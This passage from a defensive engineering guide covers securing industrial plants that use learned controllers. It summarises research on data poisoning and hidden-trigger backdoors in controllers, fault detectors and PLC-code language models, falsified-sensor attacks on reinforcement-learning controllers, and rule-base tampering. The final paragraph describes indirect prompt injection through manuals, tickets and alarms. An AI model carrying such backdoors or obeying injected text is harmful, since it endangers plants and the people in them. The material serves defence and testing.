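Faults that appear only in unusual conditions take longer to find. Suppose the altered model misbehaves in a situation that has a 10 per cent chance of occurring at each plant in any week. If one plant runs the update alone for a week and then four plants run it for another week, that gives five plant-weeks, and the chance that the fault remains hidden is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If each stage lasts ten weeks, there are 50 plant-weeks and the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. This assumes that the plants encounter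 the situation independently and that staff recognise the cause.

Even long rollout stages don't help against code that activates on a fixed date after the rollout ends. Each plant should therefore keep the previous version ready to reinstall. Long stages also delay improvements, so vendors should deliver urgent security fixes separately from new models. Plants need to control the schedule themselves, because otherwise an intruder at the vendor could skip the stages.

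### What segmentation costs and how it fails

Dividing an existing plant into zones takes equipment and staff time, and sometimes requires stopping production. Engineers have to find out which machines need to communicate, since blocking a necessary connection can halt the process. Someone also has to maintain the rules for as long as the plant runs. NCSC advises setting priorities by a device's role, the available safety backups, current threats, and the time and money a change would take. It adds that the cheapest option may not be the most effective. For the example plant, separating the PLCs from the office network would be a better start than building all eight zones at once.

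Many failures have ordinary causes. CISA lists bridged air gaps, overly permissive access rules, and misconfigured virtual networks, which separate machines by software settings instead of cables. Slow approval can also encourage staff to set up unofficial connections. A contractor who waits two days for access may leave a mobile modem behind to avoid waiting next time.

NCSC treats isolating unsupported devices as a temporary measure and wants a date set for replacing them. It also warns against using such devices to enforce security, so an unsupported firewall shouldn't protect a zone.

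Engineers can check the separation between zones during a maintenance shutdown, when a device that crashes does no harm. They connect a clean laptop in one zone and see what it can reach. In the example plant, it should reach only the zone's 25 machines and the relay. If it reaches any other device, someone has to explain or remove that connection.

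## Protect the data a controller learns from

Separate zones help keep malware away from the PLCs, but they don't protect records that have left the plant. Engineers copy months of readings and commands from the historian to an office server or a vendor's cloud, and later train a controller on them. Malware there can alter the copy and then delete itself without sending the plant a command. The harm comes months later, when engineers install a controller trained on the altered records.

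Researchers call this data poisoning. Signatures and known-good copies don't reveal it, because the model was wrong from the start.

### What poisoned records can do

The mildest result is a controller that works less well. It might let the volume in the example tank vary between 5 and 7 m³ instead of keeping it close to 6. Faulty sensors and gaps in the data have the same effect, so engineers may never suspect an attack.

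Destabilisation is more serious. The controller's corrections fit the plant so badly that each one makes the deviation larger. Operators would usually notice this soon after start-up. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is much harder to find because the controller works normally until a particular pattern of inputs occurs.

Russo and Proutiere (2021, *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*) were, to their knowledge, the first to study poisoning attacks, which alter the data a controller learns from, on controllers that engineers compute directly from plant data. In their simulations of a flexible transmission, a standard test problem in control engineering, random changes to the records did little harm. But carefully chosen changes, amounting to 20 per cent of the command record and 5.7 per cent of the sensor record by overall size, produced an unstable system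 in 88.9 per cent of simulations.

When the attacker altered the sensor values but not the commands, almost no system became unstable. Russo and Proutiere therefore recommended strict integrity checks on the recorded commands. This is good advice, but later work shows it isn't enough. The attacker in Russo and Proutiere's study could make only small changes to the sensor record, and was trying to worsen performance in general rather than cause instability.

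### How false records make a controller unstable

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, April 2026) proves that altering the stored sensor values can be enough to produce a controller that destabilises the plant. The attacker doesn't need a model of the plant or knowledge of how the designer will compute the controller. The proof assumes that the plant is linear, meaning its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the commands, that sensors measure the whole state, and that the designer chooses a linear controller that would stabilise the plant described by the records.

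The simplest case has one measured quantity. Let x be the difference between a temperature and its target, x' the same difference one step later, and u the controller's correction:

true plant: x' = 0.5x + u

plant according to the altered record: x' = 2.5x + u

Suppose the designer wants each deviation to shrink to a fifth of its size in one step. Working from the altered record, the designer chooses u = −2.3x, because 2.5 − 2.3 = 0.2. But on the true plant, each step multiplies the deviation by 0.5 − 2.3 = −1.8. A deviation of 1 degree becomes −1.8 degrees, then 3.2, −5.8 and 10.5. Without any controller, the same deviation would have halved at every step.

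Any other choice that the designer expected to work would also have failed. A deviation dies out only if the factor lies between −1 and 1. Here the true factor is always 2 less than the expected one, so any expected factor in that range gives a true factor between −3 and −1.

An attacker needs a shift of 2 to be certain of success, but a smaller shift can still do damage. If the shift were 1.5, a designer who aimed for a factor of 0.8 would get −0.7, which is stable, but one who aimed for 0.2 would get −1.3, which is unstable.

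Digge and colleagues also simulated a batch reactor with four state variables. The design software accepted the altered records and found a controller that looked stable, but the true reactor model diverged under its control. The attack still worked when they added moderate measurement noise.

An attack this strong leaves conspicuous records. In the one-variable example, the records look like those of a plant whose temperature runs away by itself, although the real plant's temperature settles. In the reactor simulation, the false values grew exponentially and soon differed greatly from the true ones. An engineer who knew the process would probably notice, but an automatic retraining program might not detect the problem.

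The equipment also limits the harm. In the example tank, a deviation from 6 m³ stays the same if inflow equals outflow, so the true factor without control is 1. With the same design goal, a shift of 2 would give the controller u = −2.8x and again a true factor of −1.8. But the inlet can supply only 0 to 0.6 m³ per minute, so if the controller acts once a minute, the swings stop growing at about 5.9 and 6.2 m³. The valve would wear out, but the tank wouldn't overflow. A reactor that can overheat within minutes may have no such margin.

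### Hidden triggers in controllers and fault detectors

Controllers that don't use neural networks can also have backdoors. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues put backdoors into two conventional types of controller, including the PID controllers common in industry, by altering the data that engineers use to tune them (*BADControl*, 2026). The resulting controllers strongly amplify oscillations at one frequency and otherwise behave normally.

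In simulations of cars with adaptive cruise control, the car with the poisoned controller crashed in every test when traffic ahead sped up and slowed down hard at the chosen frequency, while a car with a clean controller never did. Tests on small robots in a laboratory gave similar results.

An automated search for dangerous driving situations almost never found the backdoor, causing one crash in 60 runs (30 for each of the two controllers). The search always chose the manoeuvre that brought the cars closer to a collision at the next step, whereas the trigger first reduces the danger. The failure therefore reflects a weakness of that search method more than of testing in general. Engineers can also measure how strongly a controller responds to each frequency, and a sharp peak would be a warning. One of the poisoned cruise controllers amplified its worst frequency about fivefold.

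Burbano and colleagues tried two defences. The first, penalising large controller settings during tuning, cut the worst amplification of one lane-keeping controller from about 2.5 to 1.5 but left the fivefold peak unchanged. The second was to design the controller so that its amplification stays below a set limit for any alteration of the data up to a chosen size. It gives no guarantee against larger alterations.

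The researchers expect the backdoor attack to extend to industrial automation but didn't test this. In a closed plant, an attacker can't trigger the backdoor from a passing car and would probably have to disturb a sensor reading inside the plant. That is harder than attacking on the road, but an ordinary pump switching on and off at the wrong rate might trigger the backdoor by accident.

Poisoned data can also stop fault-detection software from recognising faults. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) trained a detector to recognise abnormal voltages in a simulated power network. With a backdoor, its accuracy on ordinary data fell only from 87 to 84 per cent, a drop engineers could easily blame on a weaker batch of data. When the trigger was present, the detector classified faults as normal operation. Poisoning 10 per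 cent of the training data was enough, and larger shares made the attack more effective. However, their attacker could also take part in the training process, which requires much more access than a stolen historian password would give.

Poisoned training data can also compromise language models that write PLC code. In the 2026 study *Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, models trained on poisoned examples produced malicious code in an average of about 83 per cent of requests that contained the attack's trigger.

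### What the records alone can't reveal

Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson proved in June 2026, in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, that no program can inspect a data set and certify it as clean if an attacker can rewrite even one sensor's record at will. Suppose a log shows a temperature rising by 1 degree a minute at full heat. The log could be an accurate record of a weak heater or an altered record of a heater twice as strong, and nothing in the file distinguishes the two.

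Adding sensors doesn't solve the problem of false data. Engineers who already know how the sensors relate to one another can use that to find the false one. But if they have to learn those relationships from records that include its readings, they can't be sure which relationships are real.

Unprotected records can't improve a controller's guaranteed worst-case performance, because an attacker could have written anything in them, though they may still improve its performance when nobody has tampered with them. If unprotected records are the only information about a quantity, no design method can guarantee that the quantity will stay within a limit. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every measurement with a hard safety limit should be kept in protected storage.

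They then show how protected records can restore the guarantees. Their controller plans its moves directly from recorded behaviour and works in two phases:

1. At first, it uses only the command log and the protected sensor records. It adds tiny random variations to its commands so that the plant's responses reveal enough about how it behaves.
2. From the live measurements, it learns how the unprotected quantities depend on the commands and the protected readings. It uses this relationship to recalculate the old unprotected records, and any difference from the stored values exposes tampering. It then plans with the repaired data and enforces all the limits.

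In simulation, the controller balanced a pendulum on a moving cart. The records of position and angle were protected, but the attacker had altered the record of speed. An ordinary controller of the same kind lost control in all 20 trials. One that used only the protected records followed its target but exceeded the speed limit. The two-phase controller also exceeded the limit slightly at the start, then stayed within it.

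The guarantee holds only if the plant is linear and free of noise, the command log is intact, and the protected sensors provide enough data to work out the plant's whole state. The live measurements must also be clean, so the method fails if malware falsifies current readings as well as old records.

The first phase is also a problem for a hazardous plant, because the controller does not enforce the limits on unprotected quantities until it has learned enough. With the pendulum's settings, the paper's formula requires about 40 steps, which took four seconds on the pendulum but would take 40 minutes in a plant whose controller acts once a minute. It would be safer to collect the clean measurements while a conventional controller runs the plant, and then build the new controller from them.

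### How far this applies to neural controllers

The theorems concern linear plants, but the result on detection should apply much more widely. It doesn't depend on how the designer builds the controller, and a neural network gets no extra information from the same data. A detector that worked for every plant would also have to work for linear ones, so including more complicated plants doesn't avoid the result.

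The proof by Digge and colleagues covers only linear controllers. A smooth neural controller behaves almost like a linear one close to its target, so the same arithmetic should apply there. Further away, it may respond quite differently, and the theorem does not establish whether the swings would keep growing.

There is less evidence on neural controllers, and it comes from experiments. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have studied backdoors in classifiers far more than in controllers. *When the World Lies* (2026) covers a case close to industrial practice, in which a controller learns from, or plans with, a learned model of how its surroundings respond. A backdoor in that model steered the controller towards the attacker's chosen action when a trigger appeared. The controller learned this behaviour even though its own data were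 clean, and when the trigger was absent it performed nearly as well as usual on most tasks.

Engineers may build a training simulator from plant data, as they did at ENEOS, so poisoned records could reach the controller through the simulator. A vendor's ready-made process model therefore needs the same protection as the plant's own records.

### Which records to protect first

Engineers who can't protect all the data at once should start with the commands, since both the 2021 experiments and the two-phase controller depend on them. They should then protect the readings that have a safety limit, followed by enough other readings to work out the rest of the plant's state. For the example tank, that means the inflow command, the level and the two measured flows. If engineers also train a fault detector, they need to protect the labels that mark past events as faults or normal operation, because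 changing a label is the simplest way to teach a detector to ignore an event.

The expensive part of archiving sensor data is building a trustworthy path from the sensor to the archive. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since four values a second, at 16 bytes each including the timestamp, take up about 2 GB a year.

A device close to the sensor or PLC should sign each batch of readings soon after measurement. If each batch also contains the hash of the previous batch, nobody can remove or reorder batches without breaking the chain of hashes. The archive should be write-once, so that records can be added but not changed or deleted for a set period. It also needs its own logins, separate from the office's.

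If malware falsifies a reading before it reaches the signing device, the archive will preserve the false value. Records that predate the archive are also unprotected, although engineers can compare them with old backups, laboratory results or printed logs.

### Compare the records with physics

Engineers can use their knowledge of the physical process to detect alterations that they couldn't find from the data alone. If the tank's records show an inflow of 0.25 m³ per minute and an outflow of 0.2 m³ per minute for ten minutes, the volume in the tank should have risen by 0.5 m³. If the recorded rise is only 0.2 m³, the difference between the reported and predicted values, called the residual, is 0.3 m³. Tampering, a leak or a badly calibrated meter could be the cause, and engineers shouldn't train the controller on those records until they know which.

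If the check is based on too little knowledge, it may miss a skilled attack and raise the alarm over harmless noise. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, studied a check that accepts records if any model from a broad set fits them. They found harmful alterations that leave its score unchanged. In a simulated suspension system, one such alteration made the controller severely unstable while the score stayed practically at zero. Random errors of similar size gave a very high score but did not make the system unstable.

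Tsuboi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the plant, the design method and the check itself, and a defender who knows nothing in advance about what the commands do. Plant engineers usually know something about this. At the tank, for example, each cubic metre that flows in must raise the content by exactly one cubic metre, so the check should use that value instead of estimating it from the records. At least one of the records it compares should come from the protected archive, because an attacker who can change all of them can make them agree.

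### Put a gate before retraining

If a controller retrains itself on whatever the historian contains, an intruder who alters that data can change how the controller operates the valves. Retraining should start only after someone has compared the data with the signed archive and investigated any large residuals. The new controller must then pass several trials, because each reveals different problems.

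| Trial before release | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Give the old and new controllers the same readings | Unexplained differences in their commands | A trigger that is not among the readings |
| Run the new controller in a simulator that doesn't depend on the new records | Instability and poor performance | Conditions that the simulator leaves out |
| Feed in small oscillations at many frequencies | A backdoor like the one in the cruise controllers | Triggers with a different pattern |
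| Let it calculate commands in the live plant without carrying them out | Strange commands under real conditions | Instability, because the old controller is still correcting the process |
| Let it control the plant within narrow limits | Growing swings | A trigger that doesn't occur during the trial |

The comparison with the old controller would have exposed the one-variable attack immediately. With unaltered records, the designer would have chosen u = −0.3x, because 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The poisoned controller's corrections are nearly eight times as strong.

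The simulator has to be independent because otherwise, as with fast16, the same error could be in both the design and the test.

A trial within narrow limits reveals instability quickly. If each step multiplies the deviation by −1.8, a deviation of 0.1 degrees exceeds 1 degree after four steps, and the previous controller can take over before any harm occurs. No trial of reasonable length can rule out a hidden trigger, so the records still need protection even if every new controller passes.

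Engineers should compare each new version with both its predecessor and the first approved version. An attacker who can alter records repeatedly might raise the level the tank's controller tolerates by 0.1 m³ at each retraining. Every version would look almost the same as the last, but after 20 retrainings the controller would tolerate an extra 2 m³.

For each controller release, the plant should keep the exact data set, its hash and the training settings. If engineers later discover that malware was on the historian from March to May, they can find every controller trained on data from those months and retrain it without that data.

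## Test the controller against falsified readings

A controller trained on clean records can still overfill a tank if malware changes the readings it receives while it runs. Its model file would match the known-good copy because the attacker never changes that file. Engineers therefore need to test how a controller responds to false readings before they install it.

### How a false reading becomes a wrong command

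Engineers write a learned controller's policy as u = π(s), where s stands for the current readings and u for the command. If an attacker adds an error δ to the readings, the controller calculates π(s + δ), while the process continues from its true state s. For most policies there is a number L such that, for all readings and all errors,

|π(s + δ) − π(s)| ≤ L × |δ|

The smallest such L, known as the Lipschitz constant, measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change in its readings.

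Suppose the example tank's controller has learned this rule, in m³ and minutes:

inflow = 0.2 + 0.1 × (6 − reported level)

Here L is 0.1, so a 0.5 m³ error in the reading changes the inflow by at most 0.05 m³ per minute. If the error lasts one minute, it adds 0.05 m³, which later corrections remove. But if the reading stays 0.5 m³ too low, the controller keeps adding liquid until the reported level is 6 m³, and the true level settles at 6.5 m³.

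An error that grows by 0.05 m³ a minute does more harm. Within about half an hour, the reported level settles near 5.5 m³, which keeps the inflow at 0.25 m³ a minute. The true level then rises by 0.05 m³ a minute and passes 9 m³ after about 70 minutes. Only the independent switch prevents a spill. Until it trips, the operator's screen shows a steady, slightly low level.

A small L doesn't prove that a plant is safe, because the bound with L covers one command at a time, while the effects of all the commands add up in the tank. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that errors compound from step to step in learned controllers generally.

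Feedback corrects errors that show up in the sensor's readings. If the inlet valve lets through too little, the level falls, the sensor reports the drop and the controller opens the valve further. The controller can't correct a lasting error in the sensor itself, because it has no other measurement of the level.

Feedback can also amplify an error that changes at certain frequencies. Suppose the controller acts once a minute and the readings are alternately 0.01 m³ too high and too low. With the rule above, the true level hardly moves. If the factor in the rule were 1.8 instead of 0.1, the level would swing by 0.09 m³ in each direction, nine times the error, because each correction would overshoot and add to the next one.

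Controllers that don't use AI can be vulnerable to false readings too. The tank's rule is an ordinary proportional controller that an engineer could have written by hand. *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025) found that false readings can shift a simulated two-reactor process under conventional feedback control. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues, 2025) showed, for a four-tank process, that two conventional controllers can differ in how well they withstand false readings even if they behave identically in normal operation.

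### Tests on simulated grids, wind farms and buildings

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021), the most direct comparison of learned and conventional controllers, simulated voltage control on a power grid with 39 connection points. The attacker could send the controller readings and see its commands, but knew nothing about its internal workings. The attack altered the readings by about 5 per cent.

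The average score of a conventional predictive controller fell from −1.41 to −2.44 (closer to zero is better). Two learned controllers fell from −1.42 to −8.21 and from −2.91 to −15.44. The learned controllers' results varied widely between runs, but the gap between them and the predictive controller is large. The predictive controller had one advantage, a simplified physical model of the grid, but most industrial predictive controllers also have a model of this kind.

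In more recent work, *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) simulated a grid with 123 connection points and a better-informed attacker with full knowledge of the learned policy. The attacker could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal voltage, twice the deviation that the grid's limits allow. The attack raised the number of voltage violations over 50 simulated days from 650 to 5,437.

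A cruder attack, which calculated its errors in a single step, caused only 3,000 violations, even though 92 per cent of its altered readings were wrong by the maximum amount, compared with 44 per cent in the more harmful attack. Testing a controller with large errors therefore doesn't replace testing it with errors chosen to cause violations.

In a wind farm, a learned controller can turn the front turbine slightly so that its wake misses the one behind. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated two turbines and trained an attacker program, which could see the true state of the farm, to falsify the controller's readings. Although the controller had trained with random sensor noise, in the worst case the farm produced 39 per cent less power than if the turbines had faced the wind. In one run, the attacker made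 the rear turbine's power reading drop to zero, and the controller ordered angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine.

Learned controllers do not always perform worse than conventional ones. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning only to adjust the settings of conventional controllers on a simple simulated process. When readings drifted, froze or became noisy, these combinations had lower average errors than the conventional controllers used for comparison. But this was a much easier test than the other three, because the attacker knew nothing about the controllers and did not adapt the false readings to them.

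For buildings, the evidence on performance is stronger than the evidence on security. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studied falsified readings in the control of electrical loads. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a trial in which a controller trained in a simulator ran a real building's cooling for two months and kept the temperature 68 per cent closer to target than the best rule-based controller. It reports comfort and energy figures from that trial, but none on attacks.

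### Safe controllers that became unsafe

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to earn a high reward while rarely breaking a safety rule. This protects against unsafe behavior the controller might learn in training, but not against an attacker. Behzadan and Munir (2018) pointed out in "The Faults in Our π*s" that false sensor input can force even a provably safe driving policy into a collision.

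*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how little an attacker needs to know. The attacker had 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator of the same task, but no access to the controller. From these, the attacker built a stand-in for the controller and used it to work out false readings.

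In a simulated drone task, an attack made the controller break the safety rule in about 256 of 300 steps, up from zero. In a driving task, the average number of steps above the speed limit rose from 0.01 to 11.93 per run, while the reward fell by only 4 per cent. Plant staff who watched only output and energy use could miss an attack like this.

The team then attacked a small real robot on an indoor track by altering its processed camera images and its speed measurements. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all five with random errors of the same size. Of these attack studies, only this one used physical equipment.

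The percentages do not apply to a chemical plant, which usually reacts more slowly than a robot and has separate safety systems. An attacker would still need recordings and a simulator, but can use historian data as the recordings and a stolen training simulator in place of the robot simulator. Keeping the model file secret is weak protection, because recordings from a different safe controller for the same task worked about as well as the target's own.

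### What the remedies gain and cost

**Adversarial training** exposes the controller to falsified readings while it learns. It eliminated the voltage violations in Chung and Zhang's simulation, and improved the wind farm's worst case from a 39 per cent loss to a 7.9 per cent gain. But Chung and Zhang's ordinary controller was a weak benchmark, because it broke the limits 650 times without any attack.

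The benefit also depends on which attack the controller trained against. After training against the cruder attack, Chung and Zhang's controller still allowed 257 violations under the stronger one. Fan and colleagues compared defences on a driving task and two drone tasks. In one of the drone tasks, the ordinary controller broke the safety rule in 66 steps per run, while three controllers with adversarial training broke it in 108 to 259. One of those three had trained only with random errors. In the driving task, the same kinds of training reduced the number from 97 to between 65 and 72. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) that copying adversarial training from image classifiers did not work for many control tasks. If the training attacks are too weak, the controller learns little from them,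 and if they are too strong, it can't learn the task at all.

The method takes extra computing time, and the controller may lose its ability to work under normal conditions, as some versions of the wind farm controller did. Quick and colleagues also expect that repeating the same training with different random numbers would give different results, so engineers have to test the version they will install, not just the method.

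**Smoother policies** react less sharply to any change in the readings. Zhang and colleagues trained them by penalising the controller when small errors in the readings changed its actions. With one variant of this penalty, the number of steps with violations fell from 66 to none in the same drone task and from 97 to 1 in the driving task. However, the reward in the drone task without an attack fell by more than half, from 1,137 to 553, and another variant could hardly do the task.

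Smoothing a policy helps most when the controller has sharp reactions that an attacker can exploit. The controller in the example tank has none, so a smoother policy would help little. If the factor in its rule were 0.05 instead of 0.1, a constant error of 0.5 m³ would still bring the level to 6.5 m³, and the growing error would trip the switch after 80 minutes instead of 70. The controller would also handle real changes less well. If the outflow rose to 0.3 m³ per minute, the level would settle at 4 m³ instead of 5.

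**Certified bounds** replace trials with a proof that covers every error up to a certain size. For the tank, suppose the reading is never more than 2 m³ too low and the outflow stays at 0.2 m³ per minute. Whenever the true level is above 8 m³, the reported level is above 6 m³, so the controller sets the inflow below 0.2 m³ per minute and the level falls. Errors within this limit therefore cannot trip the switch, whatever their pattern.

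Neural networks are harder to certify. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses L to calculate a limit on the worst loss of performance, but warns that a large L does not prove a policy is fragile. Engineers usually have to estimate L from the network's weights, and the estimate can be far too high. If the estimate for the tank were 1, an error of 0.5 m³ could in theory change the inflow by 0.5 m³ per minute, nearly its whole range, and the certificate would be useless even if the true L were 0.1. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) finds that bounds calculated around particular readings are often much tighter, but those bounds do not apply to other readings.

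**Redundant sensors** address the cause by giving the controller another way to judge the level. With three level sensors, it can use the middle value. If two report 6.0 and 6.1 m³ and malware changes the third to 2.0 m³, the controller still uses 6.0 m³. Buying, calibrating and separately connecting the sensors costs money. If all three values pass through one PLC, malware there can change them together.

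Different kinds of sensors can also check one another. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) combines a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor to control a simulated cart, so the controller can rely on the other two when one is attacked. The tank's flow meters could provide a similar check.

Two cheaper measures are also worth considering. One, from Huisman and colleagues, is to rewrite a conventional controller so that it behaves the same in normal operation but gives a hidden attacker less influence. Their method applies to linear controllers, not neural networks. The other is to run the process further from its limits. In another of Fan and colleagues' driving tasks, controllers that had learned to drive more slowly broke no safety rules under moderate attacks, and lost 7 to 15 per cent of their reward. If the tank's target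 were 5 m³ instead of 6, the level would take 90 minutes to reach the switch under the growing error, but the tank would run dry in 25 minutes instead of 30 if the inlet closed.

For the tank, two more level sensors would be the best investment. A smoother policy, a certificate and a wider margin only protect against errors up to a fixed size, which the growing error eventually exceeds.

### A test procedure

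Chen and colleagues want engineers to test for sensitivity to false readings during commissioning, the checks made before a controller goes into service. The following procedure runs this test in a simulator, where nothing can spill and the true state is always known.

Engineers list every reading the controller uses and falsify each one separately. Ye and Tang rank sensors by how much harm an attack on each could do and how easily a detector would notice it, which helps engineers decide which sensors to test most thoroughly. Malware in a PLC, server or network connection could change every reading that passes through it, so engineers then falsify those readings together.

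The errors should vary in size from the sensor's normal inaccuracy to its full range, including errors that make it read zero. Quick and colleagues set a separate limit for each type of reading, such as 4 m/s for wind speed and 10 degrees for wind direction, and let the error change by up to a tenth of that limit every ten seconds. The tests should include constant, growing and alternating errors. They should also use a search program to look for the most harmful combination, since random errors made the controllers in these studies look much safer than they were.

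A test has to last several times as long as the process takes to respond. With the example rule, a constant error takes about 50 minutes to have nearly its full effect. A frozen reading can take much longer. If it freezes at 5.9 m³, the tank gains only 0.01 m³ a minute, and the level takes more than five hours to reach the switch.

Engineers should use the true level to decide whether the controller passes, never the reported level or the reward. If an error is too small for anyone to notice, the controller must keep the process within its normal range without help. If the error is larger, the independent protection must act before any harm occurs. The table assumes that someone at the plant would notice errors above 0.5 m³ and that a low-level switch protects the pump.

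| False level reading | Duration | True level with the example rule | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m³ too low or too high | 1 hour each | Settles at 6.5 or 5.5 m³ | Stays between 5 and 7 m³ |
| Alternates between 0.1 m³ too high and too low, with cycles of 2 minutes to 2 hours | 10 cycles each | Swings by less than the error | Swings no more than the error |
| Worst pattern found by a search, within 0.5 m³ | 200 minutes | Stays between 5.5 and 6.5 m³ | Stays between 5 and 7 m³ |
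| Error grows by 0.05 m³ a minute | 3 hours in each direction | Reaches 9 m³ after about 70 minutes, or runs empty after about 130 | A switch stops the inflow or the pump in time |
| Frozen at 5.9 m³ | 6 hours | Reaches 9 m³ after 310 minutes | High-level switch stops the inflow |
| Drops to zero | 15 minutes | Reaches 9 m³ after 7.5 minutes | High-level switch stops the inflow |

The example controller passes the first three tests by itself and the last three only because of the switches. Engineers should run the same tests on the conventional controller that would otherwise do the job. If the learned controller does clearly worse, its energy savings have to justify the added risk. Engineers should also set a minimum for normal performance, because a controller that barely reacts could otherwise pass the tests.

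Random trials need many runs. If 300 runs with randomly chosen conditions produce no failure, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such runs would fail. This figure doesn't apply to an attacker, who would choose the conditions deliberately. The search for conditions that cause failure therefore needs its own time budget, and engineers should repeat it for every new version of the controller.

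A few of the tests are worth repeating on the real tank during a shutdown, with water in it and false values fed in at the PLC. The simulator may leave out a filter that smooths the readings or a valve that closes slowly, and either could change how quickly the level rises.

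## Protect rule bases and language-model agents

Expert systems depend on written rules, and language-model agents depend on the manuals, maintenance tickets and alarms they read. Malware can mislead either by editing a little text. Engineers have a good chance of finding the edit in an expert system because they can read every rule it applies. They can't predict how a language model will respond to every sentence it might read, so an agent needs limits that don't depend on the model.

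### What malware can change in a rule base

An expert system has a general program that evaluates rules and a separate rule base for the particular plant. *Fuzzy approach on modelling cyber attacks patterns on data transfer* (2019) describes a similar division in fuzzy controllers, which store their IF-THEN rules in one place and the parameters of their membership functions in another. A membership function converts a reading into a number from 0 to 1, such as the degree to which a level counts as "high".

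Malware can therefore change what the controller does without altering the program. The table shows how this could happen in a rule-based version of the example tank.

| Item | Tampering | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Malware deletes "close the inlet above 7 m³" | Only the switch at 9 m³ limits the level |
| Threshold | 7 m³ becomes 8.5 m³ | The inlet closes too late |
| Membership function | "High" begins at 7 m³ instead of 5 | The tank settles at a higher level |
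| Priority | "Refill quickly after cleaning" now overrides "close the inlet above 7 m³" | The level passes 7 m³ after each cleaning |
| Fact | A false entry shows the outlet pump running | The controller replaces an outflow that doesn't exist |

Suppose the controller has a single fuzzy rule, "if the level is high, close the inlet". At 5 m³ or below, the level is high to degree 0, and at 7 m³ or above, to degree 1. In between, the degree rises in a straight line. The controller then calculates, in m³ per minute:

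inflow = 0.4 × (1 − degree to which the level is high)

At 6 m³ the degree is 0.5, so the inflow is 0.2, which equals the outflow, and the level holds steady. If malware changes the two stored numbers from 5 and 7 to 7 and 9, the level settles at 8 m³ instead. It comes within 0.1 m³ of this in about 17 minutes, and the high-level switch never trips. But the margin below the switch shrinks from 3 m³ to 1 m³. If the inlet later sticks fully open, the level reaches the switch in 2.5 minutes instead of 7.5.

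The program and the wording of the rule are unchanged, so an engineer who reviewed only the wording would approve the rule. The known-good copy has to include the numbers behind words such as "high" and the rules' order of priority.

### What engineers can check by reading the rules

Comparing a rule base with its known-good copy shows exactly what has changed, such as a 5 that has become a 7. Someone who knows the tank can tell at once whether the change makes sense.

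Engineers can sometimes check every case. Under the tank's rule, the inflow changes in a straight line between the two stored numbers, so checking it at both covers every level in between. A rule base with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million combinations, and a computer can test each one against a requirement such as "the inlet is closed above 8 m³". These checks prove only that the rules meet the requirements engineers wrote down.

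Large rule bases are harder to check. Sixty true-or-false conditions have more than 10¹⁸ combinations, too many to try one by one. A complete fuzzy table with five inputs, each with seven grades, has 16,807 rules. *Fuzzy Control Strategies in Human Operator and Sport Modeling* (2009) calls enormous rule bases the only real drawback of fuzzy control and recommends using several smaller controllers instead. A controller with two such inputs needs only 49 rules, which one person can review. Someone also has to check how the smaller controllers affect one another.

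Undocumented edits can hide malicious changes to a rule base. If operators have adjusted thresholds for years without recording why, the running rule base may differ from the stored copy in dozens of places, and a malicious change looks like one more adjustment. Engineers need to review these differences with the operators before making a known-good copy. After that, the record of every change should include who made it, the date, the reason and a second person's approval.

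Some fuzzy controllers also adjust themselves. *Novel Quadrotor Manipulation System* (2019) describes a flying robot whose fuzzy controller shifts its output membership functions while it runs. An exact comparison would raise an alarm after every shift. A plant with such a controller could lock the rules and check that each membership function stays within a fixed range.

A controller with correct rules can still act on false facts. Under UNIDO's nine kiln rules, if someone changed the free-lime result from high to low while the torque was steady, the controller would cut the fuel instead of adding it. Facts that people type in therefore need the same protection as sensor readings.

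Few researchers have studied attacks on fuzzy or rule-based control. *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures* (2026) concerns image classifiers that combine neural networks with fuzzy logic, not plant controllers. *SRLR* (2025) is more relevant. It describes an attack that alters the settings of a conventional PID controller, and a defence that reconstructs readable control logic from the controller's recorded inputs and outputs. This reconstruction could expose an altered rule even if malware showed engineers a clean copy, as Stuxnet did. But the method needs trustworthy recordings, and training took 5.7 hours in one test, so it suits periodic inspections better than emergencies.

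The lack of studies is not evidence that rule bases are safe. Researchers may consider changing a threshold too easy an attack to be worth studying.

### How a document can redirect an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model can't reliably distinguish its instructions from the other text it reads. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) calls the injection indirect when the attacker puts instructions in something the agent reads later, such as a document, an email or a tool's output. In a plant, the instructions could be in a manual, a maintenance ticket or an alarm description. The injected text can affect which tool the agent uses, what values it enters and how it interprets the results.

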